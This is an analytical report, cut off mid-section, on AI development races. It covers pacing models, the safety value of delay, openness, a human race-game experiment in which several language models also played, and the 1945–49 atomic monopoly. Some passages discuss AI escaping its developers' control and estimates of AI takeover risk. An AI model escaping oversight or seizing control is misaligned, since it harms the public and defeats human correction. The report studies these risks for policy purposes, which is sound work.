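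Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, the longest lag that pacing can survive rises steeply with the hazard. With the earlier values of g, α, β and the discount rate, pacing can survive a lag of just over ten months at a constant hazard equivalent to 6 percent a year, and about six years at 9 percent. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the hazard is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

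Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before they deploy it. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside body such as METR that tracks research inside the company, could make this possible. For this to work as it does in the model, the rival must quickly learn how fast the company is advancing. An evaluator that checks whether a model is dangerous but keeps its findings confidential may be useful for other reasons, but it does not shorten the lag before the rival learns of the company's progress.

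The evaluator also has to see everything that matters. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, and they would need this information to set up the oversight that could compel companies to disclose it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that outsiders can see little of internal systems, but accepts that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets. An evaluator might protect those secrets by publishing how capable a company's internal models are without revealing how the company built them.

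The lag may do more harm in reality than in the model, where a capability brings neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes companies using their most capable systems internally to speed up AI research. A cheating firm that did this could build a larger hidden lead than L(1 − g), and its internal systems could cause a disaster before its rival knew they existed. Responding also takes time. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a delay in detecting a breach and another in acting on it, whereas the rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model can switch to full speed immediately.

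Faster detection does not always help. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. Stopping first is then a gamble, which goes better if a willing rival hears about it quickly. But fast news also gives each firm a reason to keep going until it sees the other stop. In one example, each firm gives its rival about an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive, the two can still stop together on an agreed date. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below 0.56. If real companies distrust each other this much, slow or patchy monitoring could be worse than none.

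### What an unlimited lead leaves behind

*Racing to Ruin* also shows what danger would remain if the leader had no serious rival. In this model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. The hazard comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh find that two competing firms that can see each other stop always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, where a monopolist is a firm whose rival is stuck at its starting point. A monopolist stops once the proportional gain in profit from another step is no larger than the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional return on a firm's own progress, so the last of two competing firms to stop has at least as much to gain from another step as a monopolist would.

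A monopolist can run most of the risk that competing firms would. In one example, two firms sell the same product and better technology lowers their costs. A monopolist in this market would stop advancing the technology after running about a 23 percent risk of disaster, and competition raises that to at most about 25 percent. In another example, the firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. Under one of the paper's settings, a monopolist runs about a 44 percent risk, and two rivals may run as much as 78 percent. Removing competition reduces the risk far more in the second example, but the remaining risk is still very high.

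These figures come from illustrative settings and are not estimates for AI. They do show that a company far enough ahead to ignore its rivals may still take risks for its own profit, even though it no longer has to take risks to beat them. To reduce risk further, it would have to care about the people a disaster would hurt, or answer to somebody who does.

A firm's incentive to stop also depends on how long the risk lasts. If a dangerous technology stays dangerous after development stops, a firm gains less by stopping, because it faces the existing risk either way. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firm's restraint then depends on how fast the risk is growing, and a high but steady risk may not restrain it at all. Raising the risk by the same amount at every level of technology would even prolong the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect.

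### What the results depend on

Both papers assume that firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted some of the harm to society. But the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* could also make pacing look too easy. Its race has no finish line and no decisive strategic advantage, so a given lead always raises profit by the same proportion. If being far enough ahead let a firm dominate everyone else, a leader close to that point would have a much stronger reason to keep going.

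The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also know exactly where the safety threshold is. A real leader might believe it was below the threshold when it was already well above it, and by the time it found out, it might be too far above to want to stop. In the model, only the more capable firm creates risk. If a weaker system from a less careful company could also cause a disaster, letting the follower catch up would be more dangerous than it is in the model.

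The model has only two firms, with the same top speed. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for its rival no longer racing, and it would gain much less from this if a third firm raced past them both. The model also assumes that the follower can't copy the leader's work. If it could, a leader that kept racing would find it harder to keep its lead, and would have less to lose by slowing down.

The assumption most relevant to Bostrom's guess is that safety advances at a fixed speed that nobody can increase. The leader therefore cannot use its lead to add safety measures and can only wait for the threshold to rise. If it could move researchers and computing power from capability to safety, slowing down would raise the threshold faster as well as hold capability back, and a longer lead would give it more time to do so. That could outweigh the model's result against long leads. But if safety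 researchers need the newest models to make progress, a pause might slow the threshold's rise, and a lead would then help less than it does in the model.

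## How much safety a month of delay buys, and what happens when nobody can get ahead

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at its own fixed speed, and the question is whether a leader will wait for it. Li Gan, the Texas A&M economist who also wrote *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines how much the waiting is worth in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In his main example, the first extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. Later months lower it by less, and a pause near the end can raise it.

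### How time turns into safety

Gan follows AI companies through a takeoff period, which begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A company at full speed puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and 45 percent into serving customers. At that speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months.

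Progress speeds up because better models make research more productive and the company's computing power doubles every six months. On Gan's scale of capability, a company at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half and three months to cover the second.

The danger, which Gan interprets mainly as AI escaping its developers' control, has two sources. The first, which he calls state hazard, comes from having a model in use and lasts as long as the model is used. The second, which he calls step hazard, comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Both grow with capability, and at full speed three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

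Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both. The hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−S).

A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S. That multiplies the hazard at every later stage by exp(−1.03), or about 0.36. The cumulative hazard H is the hazard summed over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent.

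### The first extra month and the fiftieth

Gan defines the value of a month as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. At full speed it is 8.3 percent a month, meaning that 0.083 comes off H:

1.386 − 0.083 = 1.303, and 1 − exp(−1.303) ≈ 0.73.

So the month lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

The 8.3 percent is the net of two effects. Arriving a month later with more safety knowledge removes about 10.8 percent, but spending longer with dangerous models in use adds back about 2.6 percent.

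Delay has diminishing returns. The table shows what happens if all companies cut their research by the same amount. Some entries come from applying the paper's formulas to its results.

| Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Extra time | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | none | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 4 months | 66% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 12 months | 47% |
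| 5% | 33 months | 15 months | 40% |
| 0.33% | 55 months | 37 months | 12% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 51 months | 6% |

The first year of delay lowers the probability by 28 points. The last 14 months in the table lower it by only 6.

The bottom row shows what Gan calls a common rule, the research share that would be best for the companies if they all had to use the same share. If the rule also required every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the probability would be 4.1 percent.

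The lower rows extrapolate the model a long way. Halving research adds only four months of delay, partly because the company's computing power keeps growing during the slowdown. By month 69 the companies would have nearly 2,900 times the computing power they started with and would be using almost none of it for capability research. Nobody knows whether the relation between compute and progress would hold under those conditions, or whether governments could keep such a rule in place. If the rule may delay the companies by at most a year, its best possible result is 47 percent.

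### When extra time adds danger

All of this depends on the companies learning something about safety in the time they gain. If they learn nothing, a month of delay has negative value at every speed in Gan's example. The companies would still train the same series of stronger models, with the same step hazard, and would spend longer exposed to each one. They would then not slow down, whether they were competing or following a common rule.

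It also matters when the delay comes. The table above spreads it over the whole takeoff period, but Bostrom wanted the leader to slow down at the end. Gan's formulas give a simple test for a complete pause. It reduces risk only if

rate of safety learning × hazard still ahead > state hazard of the current model.

The next table applies this to a pause of one month, with the growth of computing power also on hold, as in Gan's calibration.

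| Capability when the pause begins | Hazard still ahead | Probability of catastrophe with the pause |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.39 | 72% |
| Halfway (month 15) | 1.04 | 74% |
| Four fifths (month 17) | 0.55 | 79% |

An early pause adds little risk because the models are still fairly safe, and what the researchers learn during it makes every later stage safer. By month 17, the company is using a very dangerous model and less than half of the hazard is still ahead, so waiting a month then adds more risk than it removes.

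This counts against Bostrom's version of the plan, but it relies on safety research being no more productive with advanced models than with early ones. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and plans for advanced AI, argues instead in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that time late in the takeoff is the most valuable, because smarter AIs can help with the safety work. For a pause at the four-fifths mark to break even in Gan's model, researchers would have to learn about five times as fast as he assumes. That may be possible if thousands of AIs are doing the research and people can trust their results.

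A company could also take its newest model out of use during the pause, or restrict what the model can do. That would lower the state hazard, which is the main drawback of stopping late. A leader that stops training but keeps using its most dangerous model for its own research benefits much less from the pause.

### Why competing companies don't take the month

The companies in the model would all be better off if they slowed down together. They start level, and each chooses once how much compute to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a company's odds. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

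Suppose three companies are racing at full speed and one considers finishing a month later. It would lose about 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the payoff would come later and 2.5 percent because it would be less likely to win, for a total of 2.75 percent. If all three delayed by a month, the hazard would fall by 8.3 percent, but this company creates only a third of the hazard, so its delay alone would reduce it by about 2.75 percent. The loss and the benefit cancel out, so the company has no reason to slow down.

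If all three companies arrive a month later, nobody's odds change. Each loses 0.25 percent and gains the full 8.3 percent reduction in hazard, so a common rule keeps delaying them until another month is worth only 0.25 percent, which happens at 69 months.

One company's restraint achieves much less:

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability if one company holds back | Probability if all do |
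|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each row, the single company's limit brings between 27 and 30 percent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to everyone. Most of that comes from the company's own third of the hazard. In the first row, the probability would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not changed their behavior. The rivals slow down a little because each now wins about half the time, so a further head start improves its expected payoff by less. With a smaller prize, they could speed up in response to a little restraint by the company.

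The restrained company in the first row finishes about four years after its rivals, so it has almost no chance of winning the prize. Gan concludes that companies would not keep a voluntary promise to go slowly. He expects little more from the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed.

The companies in Gan's model have no leads, but his formulas give a rough idea of how much using one up would reduce the risk. Suppose a company is four months ahead and uses up the whole lead by halving its capability research. If its rivals don't react, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 72 percent. If the danger ended when the leader finished, as in the 2013 model, the leader's caution would protect everyone, and the probability would be 66 percent. Most of the benefit of a company's lead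 is therefore lost if its rivals later build equally dangerous systems without learning from its safety work.

Adding companies also makes the race much faster and riskier, because each extra rival means there is more of the prize to take from others. Two racing companies take about 28 months and run a 53 percent risk, while four take under 15 months and run an 81 percent risk. Gan's result is therefore an argument for mergers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms make the race faster.

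### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, along with the number of companies and one further probability. The AI Futures Project offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan then assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the competition so that they would choose to do so. Gan's results, such as how far a common rule would slow the companies and how much risk would remain, follow from those choices.

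The 40 percent probability matters most for the value of a month of delay. It is the AI Futures Project's guess at the risk if outside assessors estimated how dangerous each company's work is and the government set a limit. Gan sets the rate of safety learning so that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff has the same effect as this system. But the AI Futures Project expects the system to also push companies towards safer designs and closer monitoring, and to make them withdraw a model that misbehaves. Gan attributes all of these benefits to the delay. If the 40 percent is right, a month of delay by itself is probably worth less than 8.3 percent.

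Gan varied the inputs to see which results survive:

| Change to the main example | Risk when companies race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% |
| Full-speed risk of 25% | 25% | 3.8% |
| Full-speed takeoff of 36 months | 75% | 3.8% |
| Full-speed takeoff of 9 months | 77% | 9.8% |
| Safety learning a quarter slower | 89% | 7.4% |
| Safety learning a quarter faster | 66% | 4.9% |

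A common rule is much safer than racing in every row. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, for example, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 8.3 percent to 1.7 percent. The benefit of a month's delay varies more. In that same case, the first month lowers the probability by only a little over one percentage point. In a nine-month takeoff, it lowers the probability by 4 to 5 points for companies at the usual research share, because each month with a dangerous model carries more of the risk.

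Gan also tested how much of the problem comes from competing for the prize. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the companies would take 55 months and the risk would fall to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement a common rule would bring. But if each company first had to take into account all the danger it creates, removing the competition would account for only 39 percent of the improvement, because the companies would already have slowed down. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, competition would account for less than half of the problem, at 44 percent when the two methods are averaged.

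In the last row of the table, the companies cancel some of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up. They raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent, instead of the 63 percent it would reach at their old speed. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to hold back. In Gan's example, by contrast, it makes racing companies bolder, though everyone still ends up safer.

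### How much time safety plans ask for

Greenblatt's plans give a leading company 2 to 9 months, a government 1 to 3 years and an international agreement ten years. In Gan's main example, if every company took the same delay of 2 to 9 months, the risk would fall from 75 percent to between 70 and 55 percent. A shared delay of 1 to 3 years would lower it to between 47 and about 12 percent. Ten years is more than twice the delay under Gan's common rule.

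Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under the ten-year plan and 75 percent under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort. Gan's estimates are similar, at 6 and 75 percent, but the match is weak evidence because Gan cites Greenblatt's 75 percent in support of his own starting point, and both men rely on judgement to estimate how much the time would improve safety.

Plans also differ in how they use the time. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the company uses its few months to hand work over to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangement is "janky". This requires less than a full solution to the safety problem, so a short lead might be enough. But the company would have to trust AI systems with the rest of the work before it fully understood them.

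The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down without China. It puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months but expects China to need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using algorithms that American researchers discovered. An international agreement could provide years, or possibly decades.

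The same group's main proposal relies on such an agreement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario subtitled *Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's position is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

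In these plans, Bostrom's "many years" of safety work come from rivals agreeing to go slowly, not from one developer's lead. Once they have agreed, it matters much less who is in front.

### When nobody can get ahead

If companies race because each wants to be first, one remedy might be for them to publish everything they discover, so that none can get ahead. Bostrom and Gan both considered this and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

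Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) defines openness as promptly releasing all relevant code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. Such openness would narrow the gaps between developers, since they would then differ only in computing power and data.

He thinks this is dangerous for the reasons in his 2017 slides. A leader that stopped for six months of final safety work, or ran a safe system that was a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, could lose its lead and any influence over what happens next. With enough developers near the front, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

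Bostrom adds that openness may speed up AI development more than safety research. Safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so they would gain less from a general move to openness. He does favour openness about safety techniques and developers' goals.

In Gan's ideal case, every company publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from one shared frontier. A company that does more research then brings everyone's arrival forward equally, so it gains no advantage in the contest for the prize. It also raises the danger from the whole shared frontier, rather than only its own third of the total danger.

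The company deciding whether to arrive a month later faces a similar choice when it is one of three. Research that would have saved it one month now saves each of the three companies a third of a month. It gains a third of 0.25 percent from being paid sooner and bears a third of the full hazard. The thirds cancel, so the company compares the same two quantities as someone setting a common rule would. All three slow down until the takeoff period lasts 69 months, without any agreement.

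The two conclusions differ because in the open race Bostrom describes, the winner is whoever adds one last insight to a shared body of ideas. That insight is valuable because the others don't have it yet. In Gan's ideal case they get it immediately, so nobody can win by adding it. Openness therefore makes the race closer, as Bostrom feared, unless it includes the last step, in which case there is no race.

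Even complete openness would not protect against a company that ignores the risk. Gan's three companies all care about surviving and discount the future at the same rate. If one of them instead didn't believe in the danger and put 95 percent of its compute into capability research while the other two stopped theirs, the average share would be about 32 percent. By Gan's formula, everyone would then reach the end of the takeoff period in about 21 months, only three months later than in the original race. The two careful companies couldn't hold back the shared frontier, and they would have no lead to give them time to prepare for what the third one builds. Bostrom's worry about one careless developer therefore applies to Gan's ideal too, and openness makes the problem worse by letting more developers reach the frontier.

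Real releases also fall well short of Gan's ideal. Gan notes that a company that publishes late has a head start until it does, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. In his model, if a company released each advance four months after making it, the head start would raise its chance of the prize from 33 to about 40 percent, giving it a reason to race again. Many companies that release a finished model also withhold the training data and methods. Such releases help followers catch up without removing the reward for being first, which is closer to the case Bostrom warned about.

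The AI Futures Project wants to use the same incentive on a smaller scale. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes to make companies devote a minimum share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25 percent, to safety research, and to require them to publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used this compute for capability research would fund all of that research but share the benefit with its competitors. Regulators would therefore not have to decide which experiments count as safety research, which the group expects they would find very difficult.

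*AI 2040* goes further and recommends making all AI research public, but as part of a deal in which the United States and China also limit the speed of development. The AI Futures Project is less keen on the United States publishing its research alone, since China could then use American discoveries without slowing down. It adds that its view depends on whether Chinese companies would steal those discoveries anyway.

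## An experiment on players who are ahead or behind

The economic models predict what a rational leader would do with a lead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a simple race and recorded what they did. They had registered two hypotheses in advance, that people would play more safely when the risk was higher and that people's general attitude to risk would predict how they played. The data supported neither. The findings about players who are ahead or behind come from exploratory analyses that followed these null results, so they still need a separate test.

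### How the race works

Participants from the recruitment website Prolific played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's progress and previous choice. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds.

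The player who was ahead at the end won £2, and tied players won £1 each. Players also earned a few pence per round, and Unsafe always paid 2.8p more than Safe. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a cap of 60 percent, someone who won after playing Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

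A player who is ahead in this game can play Safe for a while before the rival catches up. If the rival plays Unsafe, the leader loses half a step per round, so a one-step lead lasts two rounds. Whether playing Safe is worthwhile for the leader depends on the cap. For a player who is certain to win a nine-round race, one more Unsafe choice brings in 2.8p but costs about 15p in expected earnings at the 60 percent cap and 23p at the 90 percent cap. At the 10 percent cap it costs only about 2.6p, so even a certain winner has almost nothing to gain from playing Safe.

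The table shows the average earnings of two players who always make the same choice, alongside how people played from the second round on.

| Cap on the risk | Each player earns if both always play Safe | Each player earns if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | 54p | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | 14p | 56% |

People played Unsafe equally often at the two higher caps, even though they stood to lose far more at the highest if both players were reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10 percent cap later, after people's behaviour differed from their model's predictions. That group played Unsafe significantly more often, but 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a 60 percent cap. The difference in play is no longer statistically significant in regressions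 that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

### What players did with a lead

Fernández Domingos and Han ran regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 people to find out what else was associated with Unsafe play. The strongest and most consistent predictor was the rival's last move. Suppose two players are level, both have just played Safe, and each has a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe next. If one of them had played Unsafe instead, the other's chance would have been about 65 percent.

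The evidence on leads is weaker. The main estimate is a coefficient of −0.296 for each step a player is ahead, so a larger lead is associated with less Unsafe play. Its p-value is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. That regression controls for each player's first-round choice. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 and the p-value is 0.113. Another version, which gives each pair its own baseline, has a coefficient of −0.286 and a p-value of 0.064.

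All three estimates apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the main regression adds 0.466 to the coefficient (p = 0.011), making it positive. Adding up the coefficients gives the effect of a lead in each situation. The last column shows the chance of playing Unsafe with a one-step lead, assuming the chance is 50 percent when the players are level.

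| Previous round | Effect of each step of lead | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Only this player played Unsafe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

A lead was therefore associated with more caution in pairs that were already being careful, but not among players who had just taken a risk. Fernández Domingos and Han don't give margins of error for the sums in the last three rows, so the two positive effects may be zero. Still, the table doesn't support their broader summary that being ahead reduces Unsafe play. Their single estimate for all situations is slightly positive, at 0.065 with the first-round choice included and 0.106 without it, though neither figure is statistically significant.

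One problem with all these estimates is that players can get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than their opponents, since everyone starts level and moves at the same speeds. People who like to play Unsafe will tend to take the lead and then keep playing it, which can make a lead look as if it encourages risk. The first-round choice is only a rough control for this.

For the same reason, winners played Unsafe more often than losers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, put the difference at 16 percentage points. The difference is weak evidence of how winning or losing affects people, because a player could win outright only by playing Unsafe more often than their rival.

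The rules also give followers a reason to take risks. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose can collect the extra 2.8p per round without risk, and one who might still catch up needs the extra speed. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute Unsafe play by followers to a fear of falling behind, but players who only wanted to earn more would often play Unsafe too.

### The models behind the game

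The race comes from a family of models in which companies copy successful behaviour. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) starts with companies that race in pairs and follow one of three rules: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or begin with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Companies that earn less tend to switch to the rules of those that earn more.

When the final prize is close and much larger than everyday profits, the outcome depends on how many times faster Unsafe development is (s) and on the chance that a company which always plays Unsafe suffers a setback (p). The companies are better off if they all play Safe than if they all play Unsafe when

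p > 1 − 1/s.

But Safe play only tends to win out when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 comes from adding up what each type of company gets against both types of rival. A Safe company gets half the prize against another Safe company and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe company gets the whole prize against a Safe company and half against another Unsafe one, so its total is three times as large. If Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between those thresholds, the companies would all do better if they were all Safe, but Unsafe development spreads anyway. With five companies in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent.

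If the prize is a long way off, everyday profits matter more and careful companies do better. Han and colleagues find that companies can then take too few risks, although they judge this by the companies' own earnings and don't count the effects on anyone else.

These companies don't respond to who is ahead, so the model can't show the effect of a lead. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) comes a little closer by making some companies more influential than others. A few companies compete with many rivals, while most compete with only a few. This makes Unsafe play less common in the range where recklessness would otherwise spread. Forcing the best-connected companies to play Safe reduces it further, because others copy them.

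That result suggests a prominent company could make its rivals more careful by example. But companies in the model copy successful rivals, and the best-connected companies earn more because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each company's earnings by its number of rivals, most of the benefit of the uneven network disappears. Rivals would probably follow a careful leader only if it stayed more profitable than they were.

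For the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth rule, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. If companies strongly favour whatever earns most, the model with this rule predicts Unsafe in about 99, 98 and 2 percent of choices at the three caps, far from the participants' 64, 56 and 56 percent. The model fits the participants' choices best when companies give little weight to earnings and often switch rules at random, so the fit is weak evidence about why people played as they did.

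### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the game to seven AI language models. Five were small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played against copies of itself, producing 60 sequences of choices, which the researchers compared with those of 340 people.

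The models differed from one another far more than people's average behavior differed between levels of risk. The table shows how often six of the models and the human participants played Unsafe in the first five rounds. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to predict each group's choices from five facts about the race. The last two columns show how heavily its predictions relied on the rival's last move and on the size of the lead or deficit.

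| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight on rival's last move | Weight on lead or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but it responded much less to its rival. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did but was far more cautious. The 43 percent for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. The model played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest. Its opponent was a copy that did the same, so the rival's last move mostly indicates which cap was in force. This pattern of play is close to the one that would earn the two copies the most money, and the human participants'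 play was far from it.

People also played in more varied ways. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns. Human players used all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was in first place and 33 percent when it was last. Falling behind seems to have made it play Unsafe more often, although "first place" includes ties. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often in first place (84 percent) as in last (87 percent). When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often in first place (63 percent) than in last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues think this reversal is probably because the players who choose Unsafe most often tend to end up in front.

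Such descriptions had a much larger effect than race position. In two-player races, changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for gambling was almost unrelated to how they played.

It is unclear how well the seven models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The larger models may do much better. Even so, results that vary this much with the model and the prompt can't be used to predict what people would do, let alone companies.

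### What carries over to AI companies

The finding most likely to carry over to AI companies is that people respond to Unsafe play with Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people often copy their opponent's last move in other repeated games too. If companies do the same, a leader's willingness to slow down will depend on its follower's recent behavior as well as the size of the lead. This would fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader may slow down only if it expects its rival to pace after catching up.

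The experiment is a poor guide to how companies weigh catastrophic risks, because a setback in the game hurts only the winner. An AI catastrophe would also hit the follower and the public. A follower that understood this would have a reason for restraint that losing players in the experiment lacked. Han and colleagues tried sharing the damage between competitors in their 2019 model, and found that it made little difference when the prize was large and close. But a careful company in that model has almost nothing left to lose once a rival has won, whereas the people running a real company could still lose their lives.

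The participants were also individuals playing for £2. They had two minutes for each choice and knew exactly what their own risk was and how far their rival had progressed. An AI company's decision to pause could cost it billions of dollars and would involve managers, investors and perhaps governments, who don't know the risk precisely and can't see everything their rivals have built. Larger stakes might make companies more careful than the participants, or more reluctant to give up a prize.

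Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't test it, because every participant faced one rival under the same competitive rules. To test it, they would need to compare these races with ones in which the prize for winning was smaller or players had no rival.

The most important difference for Bostrom's guess is where leads come from. An AI company can get ahead through better researchers or more computing power and still be careful. In the experiment, people could get ahead only by taking more risks than their rivals, so the leaders were disproportionately the people least inclined to play Safe. A fairer test would give randomly chosen players a head start of several steps and see whether they played Safe more often than players who started level. It could also make a setback wipe out both players'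 earnings, so that a reckless leader could hurt the follower too.

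## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States once held a lead about as long as the one Bostrom hoped for, in a technology that some of its makers thought could end civilisation. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. During those four years the American government offered to put atomic energy under international control, but it also kept building bombs. After the monopoly ended, it built the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

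### The race against Germany

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb, grew out of a fear that Germany would build one first. Scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom in 1938, and many people believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his colleagues. His warning also helped his case for a larger American effort.

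Germany decided not to attempt a bomb at about the same time as the United States moved from research to production. German experts thought the work would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed. The army also needed the labour and materials for other weapons.

American leaders took more than two years to be sure of this. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere, because it could easily follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while reports kept arriving that Germany had enough raw material. The Alsos mission followed the Allied armies to seize German laboratories and scientists. In November 1944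 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945.

The work did not slow down. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Americans designed the bomb. By then the target had shifted from Germany to Japan. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that the project's emphasis would change if the country meant to use the bomb against Japan. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, whose warnings about Germany had helped to start the project, wrote a petition asking President Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. Seventy scientists signed it.

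A developer that starts work to beat a dangerous rival may therefore continue after learning that the rival isn't racing. But the United States was still at war, and its leaders wanted the bomb in order to win, so they had a reason to hurry besides being first.

### How long the monopoly would last

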